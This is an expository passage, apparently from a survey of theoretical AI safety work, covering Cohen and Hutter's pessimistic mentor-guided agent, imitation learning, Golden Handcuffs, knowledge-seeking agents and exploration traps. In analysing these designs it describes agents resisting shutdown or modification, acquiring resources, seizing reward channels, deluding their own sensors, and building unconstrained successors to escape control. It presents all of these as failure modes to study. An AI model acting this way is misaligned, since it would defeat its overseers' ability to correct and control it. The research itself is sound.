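Suppose the robot is certain that the mentor would take the shortcut. At β = 0.98, $Y$ is 0.5. With probability 0.90 the robot draws the leading model, where the mentor's policy is better by 0.4, and $Z$ is smaller than that one time in five. With probability 0.07 it draws the runner-up, where the advantage is 0.3. Altogether it defers about 19 per cent of the time. If the mentor then takes the shortcut and earns a reward that was impossible under the disaster model, that model's weight drops to zero, and from then on the robot takes the shortcut itself. At β = 0.95, where the robot is already willing to take the shortcut, it defers only 4.5 per cent of the time.

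The condition $Y=0$ covers situations in which every available policy might earn nothing, and the mentor then always takes over. To keep this from happening forever, the designers must ensure that every real reward stays above some small positive number. According to the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, breaking this rule would undermine only the performance results, not the safety results.

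The mentor only has to act safely and does not have to supervise the agent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though the same person would never take those actions by accident.

### Matching the mentor

As with BoMAI, the performance results assume that both the environment and the mentor's policy are realizable. Under this assumption, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time. The probability that the agent defers also goes to zero.

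The proof starts from the fact that a world-model eventually loses its weight if it keeps mispredicting what the agent observes. The models that stay in the top set therefore come to agree about the results of the agent's actual behaviour, and the worst case over them approaches the truth. Suppose the mentor's policy still stayed better by some fixed margin. Then $X$ would repeatedly exceed $Y$, and the agent would keep deferring with at least some minimum probability. It would see the results of the mentor's next action, then of the next two actions, and so on, until the top models predicted all of these correctly. The agent would then match the mentor's performance unless the mentor's advantage always lay further in the future. But distant rewards count for almost nothing, so they cannot make up a fixed margin.

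This argument doesn't estimate how long any of it takes. The result also shares a weakness with asymptotic optimality, since a robot at the bottom of a ravine counts as matching the mentor if the mentor could do no better from there.

### The precedent theorem

The safety result applies to any event $E$ that a program can check from the agent's history and latest action, within limits on computing time and memory that the designer chooses. For example, $E$ might be "the robot has just left the paved road". The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$, meaning that either the mentor chooses the action that first causes $E$ or $E$ never happens.

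The proof uses a world-model $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. If $\mu$ is on the agent's list and a program can check $E$ within the limit, $\mu_E$ is on the list too. Its prior weight is $c$ times that of $\mu$, where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on $E$.

As long as $E$ has not happened, both models give every observation the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio $c$ to 1. The agent can therefore never rule out from ordinary experience that $E$ would be a disaster, and this protects people. The same arithmetic made the camera model dangerous in Cohen and Hutter's story of the magic box.

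The models outside the top set together have less than $1-\beta$ of the posterior weight, so if $\mu_E$ has more than $1-\beta$, it must be in the set. Any policy that would cause $E$ with its next action then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers a policy with a positive worst-case value if there is one and otherwise defers to the mentor, so it does not cause $E$ in either case.

The protection can fail only if the weight of $\mu_E$ falls too low, which requires the weight of $\mu$ to fall too low. Evidence can be misleading, so the true model may lose weight for a while. But the probability that its weight ever drops to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$. This is Doob's martingale inequality, and its logic is that of a fair bet: if one over the true model's weight rose $k$-fold more often than this, a gambler could buy at the start, sell at the peak and make a profit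 on average, which a fair bet does not allow. With $w$ for the prior weight of the true environment, the result is

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

One corollary is that, as β approaches 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor has no chance of taking, if a program can check this within the limit. A probability of exactly zero is a strict requirement for a human mentor, because people occasionally do almost anything.

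### What the bound demands

Suppose $c$ is $10^{-6}$, the true environment has a prior weight of 0.5, and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure. Then $1-\beta$ must be $0.01\times10^{-6}\times0.5$, or $5\times10^{-9}$. The agent therefore has to guard against every model in a set that accounts for all but five billionths of its beliefs.

In practice, β would have to be even closer to 1 than these numbers suggest. If prior weight halves with each extra bit of program, $c=10^{-6}$ corresponds to an event that takes about 20 bits to describe, which is less than three characters of text. For an event that takes 100 bits, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $4\times10^{-33}$. A test for "this action leads to a catastrophe" would surely take far more bits. Designers do not need to write the test, but they need some idea of its length to choose β.

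The assumed value of 0.5 for $w$ is less of a problem, because the designer can let the mentor control many steps at the start and then use the resulting posterior as the new prior. By then, the true environment may have gained most of the weight.

One β protects against many events at once. Protection can fail only if the true model's weight falls too low. If the weight stays high enough to protect against an event with $c=10^{-6}$, it also protects against every event with a larger $c$, so the same 1 per cent chance of failure covers all of them together. But these events include harmless and beneficial ones, which the agent avoids just as carefully until the mentor has caused them.

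Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would still outperform many human mentors. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what those people have seen. This argument applies to an agent with β = 0.99, but the precedent theorem needs a β many orders of magnitude closer to 1. An agent that pessimistic can exploit only patterns it is almost certain of.

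### Why it might leave its reward alone

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal reason to expect less reward intervention. Suppose, as in the magic-box story, that two world-models fit the past equally well. In one, reward equals the number someone types at a keyboard, and in the other, it depends on how satisfied the human operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to seize the keyboard to test which model is correct.

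A pessimistic agent that includes both models judges the experiment by its result in the satisfaction model, where seizing the keyboard can only annoy the operators and waste time. If the agent's normal work earns 0.7 in both models, and the failed experiment would reduce this to 0.69 in the satisfaction model, the experiment's worst case is at most 0.69, so the agent keeps working regardless of what it might gain in the keyboard model.

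The argument depends on the satisfaction model being in the top set. If its posterior weight is too small, the agent may plan with the keyboard model alone and behave just as AIXI's critics fear. The paper presents this argument as a motivation for pessimism and does not claim to have settled the matter. The precedent theorem offers more formal support, since a trusted mentor would never seize a keyboard, but the theorem again requires the event to have a short enough description.

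### A mentor who flips coins

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, but they found a simple counterexample. The two actions are heads, which always earns a reward of 1, and tails, which always earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 on average.

The agent's own policy has to be worth at least 3/4 in the limit, but it is deterministic, so it cannot copy the coin. If it alternated between tails and heads, its value would be slightly below 3/4 each time it was about to play tails, because the lower reward comes first and counts for more. To match the mentor's value, it has to play heads more than half the time. The proof shows that the long-run share of heads stays above one half by a margin that does not depend on β.

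An outside observer could detect this. Let $E$ be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the choices come from a coin with a slight bias towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would be unlikely. With the agent in charge, $E$ happens with probability one if the bias in the observer's hypothesis is small enough, however pessimistic the agent is.

This result is compatible with the precedent theorem. The theorem applies to $E$, because a short program could do the observer's calculation, but it makes an exception for actions the mentor chooses. Together, the two results imply that when β is close enough to 1, the flip that finally convinces the observer is nearly always the mentor's. The agent stops short of causing $E$ itself, but its earlier choices have left $E$ one ordinary flip away. Once the mentor has caused $E$, the precedent exists and $\mu_E$ no longer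 restrains the agent.

In this case the departure is welcome, because heads is the better choice. With a more dangerous event, the same exception would be a gap in the guarantee, because a mentor who never causes a catastrophe when working alone might still complete one after an agent has taken the first steps toward it.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

A designer who wants the agent to stay close to the mentor can drop the reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same pessimism to an agent that only tries to act as the mentor would. Earlier theory on imitation covered only environments that reset, where, for example, a driving agent gets a new car after each crash. The agent in this paper learns while acting in an environment that never resets.

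The imitator keeps a posterior over policies that the mentor might be following. It ranks these policies from most to least probable and includes a policy in its top set if that policy's weight is at least α times the total weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses a small α, and a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. The imitator then picks each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

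Suppose one policy in the set turns left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, while another turns left with probability 0.4 and right with 0.6. The imitator turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks the mentor with probability 0.3. If the mentor's policy is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would.

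Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is now the prior weight of the mentor's policy. They also prove that questions to the mentor become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\theta_t^{\,3}\ \le\ |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

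The imitator was tested on a toy problem in which a mentor at a travel agency picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The mentor chooses each feature at random, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. A client quits if the record of recommendations makes some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the right one. The imitator considers all $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies.

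Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. No client needs anything on most steps, so the requests were about 4 per cent of the recommendations. The bound is far less informative than the experiment. With the paper's α of $10^{-14}$ and equal prior weights, its right-hand side is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the sum on the left could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step.

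The imitator has a safety guarantee that an event sufficiently unlikely when the mentor acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The coin-flip example shows that the pessimistic agent has no such guarantee. The imitator's guarantee covers events that a human mentor causes only very rarely, as well as those the mentor never causes. It requires the environment to react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

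The guarantee is numerically very weak, however. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.5 for the mentor's policy, α = 0.005 and a run of 100 steps, the bound falls below one only if the event's probability under the mentor has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. The paper leaves open whether better rates are possible. It names realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly, and choosing α well requires an estimate of $w$.

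Cohen's Oxford thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), presents the pessimistic agent and the imitator as applications of one theory. Cohen argues that both need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty, and offers one for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The standard method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, while the computing time of Cohen's version grows only slightly faster than the number itself. For a million points, the standard method takes roughly $10^{18}$ operations and Cohen's takes roughly $2\times10^{7}$. Cohen's version outperformed other fast methods on prediction benchmarks, but a Gaussian process represents uncertainty about a single function, which is far simpler than a posterior over whole environments.

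### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. Their agent averages over all its world-models, as AIXI does. But its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number, even though the designers keep real rewards between 0 and 1. An agent used to rewards near 1 can gain little by trying something new, but it believes it could lose a great deal.

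Suppose the disaster model in the delivery example gives the shortcut a value of $-L$ instead of 0. The shortcut's average value is then $0.866-0.03L$. With $L=10$ this is 0.566, so the robot takes the shortcut. With $L=20$ it is 0.266, so the robot takes the usual road. Unlike the rule with β, this rule weighs how bad a disaster would be against how likely it is.

A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or below. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its predicted value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The mentor therefore takes over if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$, which is about two in a million when $L$ is a million.

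The agent can't rule out such a disaster after a simple event that has never happened before. For each program that reads the history and stops at a particular moment, its prior includes worlds that run normally until the program stops and pay $-L$ from then on. This is the role that $\mu_E$ played in the earlier proof. But the earlier proof attached the disaster only to the true world-model, whose weight can dip. Ebtekar and Cohen attach it to every model in the mixture, so the disaster always keeps a fixed minimum share of the agent's belief. Their safety result consequently holds with certainty, and its proof does not use the weight of the true environment at all. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for $E$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $E$, then

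$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

is enough to ensure that the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does.

The agent also has to learn what its mentors know, so at random times it hands over control for a longer stretch. The proof uses a schedule in which these handovers slowly become rarer. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, mentors still control about 70 per cent of the steps after a million steps, and about a quarter after a billion. Eventually the agent performs at least nearly as well as its best mentor at all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such rate.

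The rate is useful only if $L$ is modest. If $K(E)+C$ were only 20 bits, $L$ would be about a million. The performance bound contains the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$, so until $T$ reaches about $3\times10^{38}$ steps, the bound is worse than assuming that the agent always earns nothing. As with BoMAI's memory penalty, the settings that strengthen the safety guarantee also weaken the learning guarantee.

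| | Pessimistic agent | Querying imitator | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentor takes over | when the mentor might earn more than the agent's worst case, or the worst case is zero | when the top models of the mentor disagree | when predicted value is −1 or less, and at random times |
| Realizability | for the environment and the mentor's policy | for the mentor's policy | for the environment, in the performance result only |
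| Performance | at least the mentor's, with no rate | approaches the mentor's behaviour | close to the best mentor's or better, with a rate |
| First occurrence of a simple event that mentors never cause | probably avoided if β is high enough | unlikely if α is well chosen | always avoided if $L$ is large enough |

Achieving the certainty in the last column makes an agent harder to compute. The Golden Handcuffs agent needs a prior over all programs, which no computer can evaluate exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent can work with a restricted list of models that a computer could run in principle, though with the drawback worked out above. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that engineers might adapt existing machine-learning methods to approximate their agent, and that experiments will have to show whether any value of $L$ gives a workable balance between caution and usefulness.

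They also describe two ways their agent could fail even if the theorem holds. First, a mentor inherits whatever situation the agent has created, so a policy that is safe from the start may not be safe from that point. The coin-flip example already has this problem. Second, the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could still take control of the original agent, but might have no power over the successor.

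## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

A knowledge-seeking agent receives no reward and instead chooses its actions to learn as much as it can about its world. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) places it halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs every program that might have produced the data. Unlike Solomonoff induction, the agent acts as well as predicts. It needs no teacher to give it rewards, so there is no reward process for it to take over.

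Such an agent might still cheat in another way, by faking its observations, because any agent that scores itself on what it observes could gain by doing so. The same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compared four kinds of agent to see which would fake their observations.

### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs before they reach it. A robot that can hold a photograph in front of its own camera has a crude delusion box. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a short program. The box runs the program on the world's response, and the agent sees only the result. The four agents all plan as AIXI does but maximise different things.

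| Agent | What it maximises | What it would make the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | total reward | a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | how soon its observations meet a goal | observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | number of correct predictions | a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | weight of the world-models it rules out | nothing for long, since fakes rule out no models |

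The reward seeker uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ its average reward per step without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone gives at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. This threshold is two thirds for an agent that averages 0.5 per step without the box, and about 91 per cent for one that averages 0.9.

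The goal seeker needs much less evidence, because its score halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If three faked observations would count as success and actually reaching the goal takes ten steps, it uses the box as soon as $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is under 1 per cent. The prediction seeker can feed itself an endless row of zeros and predict every one correctly. Both agents lose their real observations of the world, whereas the reward seeker can fake only its reward and leave the rest of its input unchanged.

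The knowledge seeker gains only when an observation rules out world-models. Suppose it has eight left, all equally likely, and all of them include a delusion box. If it makes the box show zeros, all eight models predict zeros and each keeps its weight of 1/8. If it instead reads an accurate sensor for which four models predict one reading and four predict another, it can rule out half of them. Orseau explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the agent cannot put new knowledge into the world because it already knows what it would put there.

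Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not claim to have proved them. They argue only that an idealised knowledge seeker, which plans with full knowledge of the true world, "will not consistently use" the box. They expect a knowledge seeker that is still learning to behave similarly.

Orseau thought that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another candidate, which Hibbard developed in 2012. An agent with a model-based utility function scores the state of the world according to its learned model, so it gains nothing by covering its camera if the model records that the camera is covered. The model has to be accurate, but the defence is that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, an agent might shoot itself with a pistol that it mistook for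 a hair dryer.

### Entropy and information gain

Orseau's first agent has a flaw of its own, which comes from how it measures knowledge. It seeks entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about what it will observe. A later version seeks information gain, the expected change in its posterior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define both quantities over all the observations in the agent's remaining lifetime. For a single observation, in the notation used earlier for the Bayesian mixture, they are

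$$H=-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\log_2\xi(e\mid h,a),$$

$$I=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}.$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the mixture's prediction. The information gain $I$ compares each model's prediction with the mixture's, and BoMAI uses the same kind of quantity to decide when to call its mentor. If $H_\nu$ is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew that model $\nu$ was right, the two are related by

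$$I=H-\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,H_{\nu}.$$

Information gain is therefore entropy minus the part that comes from randomness in the world. In the button example, the first press has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Randomness accounts for 0.675 bits, and the remaining 0.296 bits come from the agent's uncertainty about which model is right.

The difference matters for an agent that can either watch rolls of an eight-sided die or pull a lever. The lever turns on a red light in one possible world and a green light in another, and the agent considers both worlds equally likely.

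| Action | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Watch one roll of the die | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Pull the lever for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Pull the lever again | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Every model gives each face of the die a probability of 1/8, so the mixture does too. The entropy of a roll is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but $I$ is zero because the ratio inside its logarithm is always one. The agent is uncertain about the lever only because it does not know which world it is in, and it finds out by pulling the lever once.

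Over a lifetime of ten steps, rolling the die every time gives 30 bits of entropy, while nine rolls and one pull of the lever give 28. The entropy seeker therefore never pulls the lever and never finds out which world it is in, while the information seeker pulls it once. Orseau said in the interview that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that this could reasonably count as self-delusion.

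The problem disappears in a deterministic world, because each model gives every observation a probability of one or zero. Every $H_\nu$ is therefore zero, and the two quantities are equal. Orseau's original proof that the agent explores optimally covers only deterministic worlds.

Even there, Leike and Hutter found that the entropy seeker can prefer a useless action to an informative one. Some programs print a few observations and then stop, so the probabilities in a mixture of programs can add up to less than one. In their example, one action would show the agent which of two worlds it is in, but each world produces an observation with a probability of only 0.1. The other action produces the same observation in both worlds, with a probability of 0.5. Without a correction, the formula gives the informative action a score of 0.432 and the useless one 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities so that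 they add up to one solves the problem.

### What the information seeker learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, built an agent that maximises information gain and named it KL-KSA, for Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent. It can work with any countable list of world-models, including the list of all computable worlds with randomness in them. In the form in which Leike and Hutter report it, the optimality theorem concerns deterministic computable worlds. With probability one,

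$$V^{\pi}(h)\to V^{*}(h),$$

where $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the information the agent's policy can expect to gain after history $h$, and $V^{*}(h)$ is the most that any policy could expect to gain. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward.

In a deterministic world, the amount left to learn shrinks because of how the agent updates its beliefs. After each observation, the agent divides the true model's weight by the probability that the mixture gave to that observation. An observation with a probability of 1/2 therefore doubles the weight, which can never exceed one. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million, the agent can make at most 19 observations to which the mixture gave a probability of 1/2 or less.

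Orseau and his co-authors also prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The standard convergence result for Bayesian agents covers only the actions they do take. If KL-KSA's leading models disagreed about an untried action, the agent would expect to learn something from that action and so would have a reason to try it. As with the other agents, the result requires the true world to be on the agent's list of possible worlds.

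No computer can run KL-KSA with the full list of computable worlds. Leike and Hutter show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, a program can make successive guesses that eventually settle on a policy within any chosen margin of the best. The same is true of AIXI. They also prove that a program can find the exactly optimal policy in the same way if it can consult a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program will ever halt. They expect that the program needs this device, but have not proved it.

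### Experiments in a browser

Small versions of these agents can run in a web browser. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter, presents JavaScript implementations of AIXI and its variants that anyone can watch. Aslanides knew of no earlier experiments comparing such agents in non-trivial worlds.

The main world is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. A dispenser on one tile gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there.

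Aslanides gave the agents one of two model classes. In one class, the models differ only in where the dispenser is, so the agent can learn at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits about its location. In the other, each tile is a separate unknown that might be empty, a wall or a dispenser. An agent with this class knows much less at the start, and finding one dispenser doesn't tell it whether there are others. Even the reward-maximising agent that stands in for AIXI keeps exploring after finding the only dispenser, and earns less reward as a result.

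Planning takes the most computation. With five actions and only two possible outcomes for each, there are a million possible futures six steps ahead. AIXIjs therefore uses ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates a limited number of futures in the agent's model, keeps an average score for each action, and spends more simulations on the actions that look promising. With very few simulations, even an agent that already knew the true maze could not find the dispenser.

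In the "hooked on noise" experiment, one tile of a maze shows random observations and gives no reward. Aslanides compared KL-KSA with two entropy seekers, one that scores an observation by the logarithm of its improbability and one that uses the probability itself. As one would expect from the die and the lever, both entropy seekers got stuck on the noise and failed to explore, while KL-KSA explored the maze normally.

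In the ordinary maze with the smaller model class, both entropy seekers unexpectedly earned significantly more reward than the agent that was trying to maximise it. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for this. Part of the explanation may be that the dispenser is itself a source of noise. A payout with probability 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 bits at every step, so an entropy seeker that finds the dispenser has a reason to stay. This would not explain why the reward maximiser did badly.

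Aslanides also built a version of the delusion box, a tile that makes every later observation maximally rewarding. The reward-maximising agent searched for the dispenser until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps. It then went straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterwards.

### What the agent would do to learn more

Nothing in these mazes could come to harm, so the experiments do not test whether a knowledge seeker is safe. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended and does not deceive itself. But its design leaves out everything people value except knowledge.

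They examined one consequence in a setting where the environment can overwrite the agent's program. Under reasonable conditions, a reward seeker with a delusion box then acts purely to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can only lose it. The knowledge seeker does more than survive, because survival alone teaches it nothing. But it still has to prevent others from modifying it, because a damaged agent would learn less. An agent that expected to learn one bit a day for a thousand days would lose almost a thousand bits if its operators shut it down tomorrow.

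The same calculation gives the agent a reason to acquire energy, computers and laboratories, even if people are using them. It gives the agent no reason to spare people, because they have value in the formula for $I$ only as something to learn about, and an experiment that kills its subjects can be as informative as one that doesn't. Cohen left BoMAI's exploration to a mentor because of this kind of danger. Without a reward, the operators also lose their means of telling the agent what they want it to do.

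A knowledge-seeking agent keeps maximising whatever information remains, even after it has learned nearly everything. In one of Aslanides's runs, KL-KSA ventured deep into the maze within 14 steps and reached the dispenser at step 72. By step 200 it had long since visited every tile it could reach, but it was still moving around to refine its estimates. This is harmless in a maze, but an agent in the real world might use enormous resources for an equally small improvement.

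### Curiosity and traps

Exploration can also destroy the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable world, meaning that they eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are. It shows that, with probability one, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it.

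An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to situations, recognisable by a program, in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent must end up either destroyed or unable to do anything that carries a real risk of destroying it. Cohen and his co-authors call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent would have to lose much of its normal ability before reaching either state.

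The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent can never settle permanently into nearly maximal reward in the true world. The result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time, because they explore enough.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it will jump off a ledge only three times. There is a computable world that is identical to the true one until the fourth jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent must do well in that world too, but if it never jumps a fourth time, it can't distinguish the two worlds and misses the reward. It must therefore keep jumping. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, the probability that it survives 459 jumps is below 1 per cent, and this probability approaches zero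 as the jumps continue.

The safety proof for the pessimistic agent also uses an imagined world, but one that gives no reward after an unprecedented event, so the agent leaves the event to its mentor. In the argument here, the imagined world gives the maximum reward after the event, and an agent that is guaranteed to be optimal must find out whether that world is real.

Some agents are asymptotically optimal only on average, so they can keep making mistakes as long as the mistakes become rare enough. For these agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result: either an event happens, or the share of the agent's time during which it is accessible shrinks toward zero. Both results apply to any event, including the death of every person within the agent's reach. However, the agent may be destroyed first, which would make the other event inaccessible.

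The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. In a simplified example, a Bayesian agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the risky action never giving a reward. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the agent's probability that it ever will falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

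A commenter under *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper, objected that an agent needs such exhaustive exploration only if it takes absurd worlds seriously. People, the commenter argued, know that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and can act well without checking. The reply was that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up some knowledge and risking destruction. Still, the objection points to a real limit, since the theorem applies only to agents that must do well in every computable world. A designer can avoid it by setting a weaker requirement.

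The theorem doesn't cover KL-KSA, because KL-KSA doesn't maximise reward. But it covers two reward-maximising agents that also explore to gain information. Lattimore's BayesExp seeks information for a stretch of time whenever the amount it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise seeks reward. Inq explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. According to Cohen and colleagues, exploration leaves both agents destroyed or incapacitated.

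One result seems to point the other way. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Orseau explains that every observation inside a trap is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn nothing there. The agent therefore avoids traps it can foresee, but it may still risk falling into an unknown one.

A knowledge-seeking agent is careful only while it still has something safe to learn. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to a trap or an empty room, and the agent can learn ten bits elsewhere. Opening the door would teach it one bit but might stop it from learning the other ten, so it leaves the door shut. Once it has learned those ten bits, it has one bit to gain and nothing to lose, so under the formula it opens the door.

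Cohen and colleagues tested several agents in a version of the AIXIjs maze in which each tile had a 20 per cent chance of being a permanent trap. BayesExp, Inq and an agent based on Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. The fourth agent, Mentee, uses expected information gain to decide when a mentor should act. BoMAI does the same, but Mentee has no box or episodes. Mentee's mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random.

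Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the other three agents, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison favours Mentee, because only its mentor knew where the traps were. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but it has no safety guarantee the rest of the time, when it might still walk into a trap because its world-model is wrong.

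## Three views on what these proofs say about neural networks

The proofs depend on an explicit list of weighted world-models, which a trained neural network does not have, and researchers disagree about how useful the proofs are for such networks. Some expect the theory to guide practice once better approximations exist. Others would keep only a design feature, such as the short horizon or the request for help, and test it without relying on the proofs. A third group thinks the theory describes a kind of agent that training does not produce, so neither its warnings nor its remedies apply.

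### Theory before practice

Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can analyse "future AI" formally, because the phrase doesn't refer to any particular algorithm. They argue that without a definite algorithm, all design and analysis would be hand-waving, so they analyse one that exists only on paper.

Cohen and colleagues cite minimax as a precedent. A minimax player follows every possible continuation of a game to its end, then picks the move with the best result against the strongest replies. Chess has far more continuations than any computer could examine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, examines only a small selection of them and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Cohen and colleagues think nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero before minimax. They expect a design for unambitious agents to become relevant "abruptly"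 once people can approximate general intelligence with a practical amount of computing.

Studying an ideal agent has another advantage. The argument for BoMAI is about incentives, so it doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable. Even an omniscient BoMAI would have nothing to gain outside its room. Experimental results from a weak network, however, may not hold for a stronger one, which may find strategies that the weak one could not.

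Cohen and Hutter are similarly hopeful about the pessimistic agent. They write that practical approximations may preserve its results, and that the agent will benefit when good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning arrive. This is plausible because the agent uses one posterior both to predict reward and to find the worst case, so improving the posterior to make agents more capable might also make them more cautious.

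However, the comparison with minimax works better for ability than for safety. A perfect minimax player never loses a position that it could draw. AlphaZero kept the general method but not this guarantee, and it has lost games. The missing guarantee matters little in chess, where a failure means one lost game and the developers can count the results, but the guarantee is the reason to use BoMAI or the pessimistic agent.

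Better heuristics might also approximate the high-weight models in the posterior well but lose the low-weight ones that pessimism depends on. In the earlier example, the delivery robot gave its disaster model a weight of 0.03. If an approximation saves computing time by dropping every model with a weight below 0.05, the shortcut's average value rises only from 0.866 to 0.893, which an ordinary test of the robot's predictions could easily miss. But at β = 0.98 the shortcut's worst-case value rises from 0 to 0.8, so the robot takes the shortcut.

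Cohen acknowledged this kind of risk in the forum post about his and Hutter's agent, writing that people might never find heuristic approximations that preserve the safety results. He expected the most powerful approximations to replace proper Bayesian reasoning and planning with the best available AI. He also said it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety.

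### Keeping the design feature

A designer can use the features these proofs analyze without claiming that the proofs apply to a neural network. Cohen and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that future systems could incorporate BoMAI's features "with proper analysis and justification". That condition matters because the memory-cell model shows that a safe-looking causal diagram was not enough to ensure safety even for an agent with fully specified beliefs, so it can hardly be enough for a network whose beliefs nobody can list.

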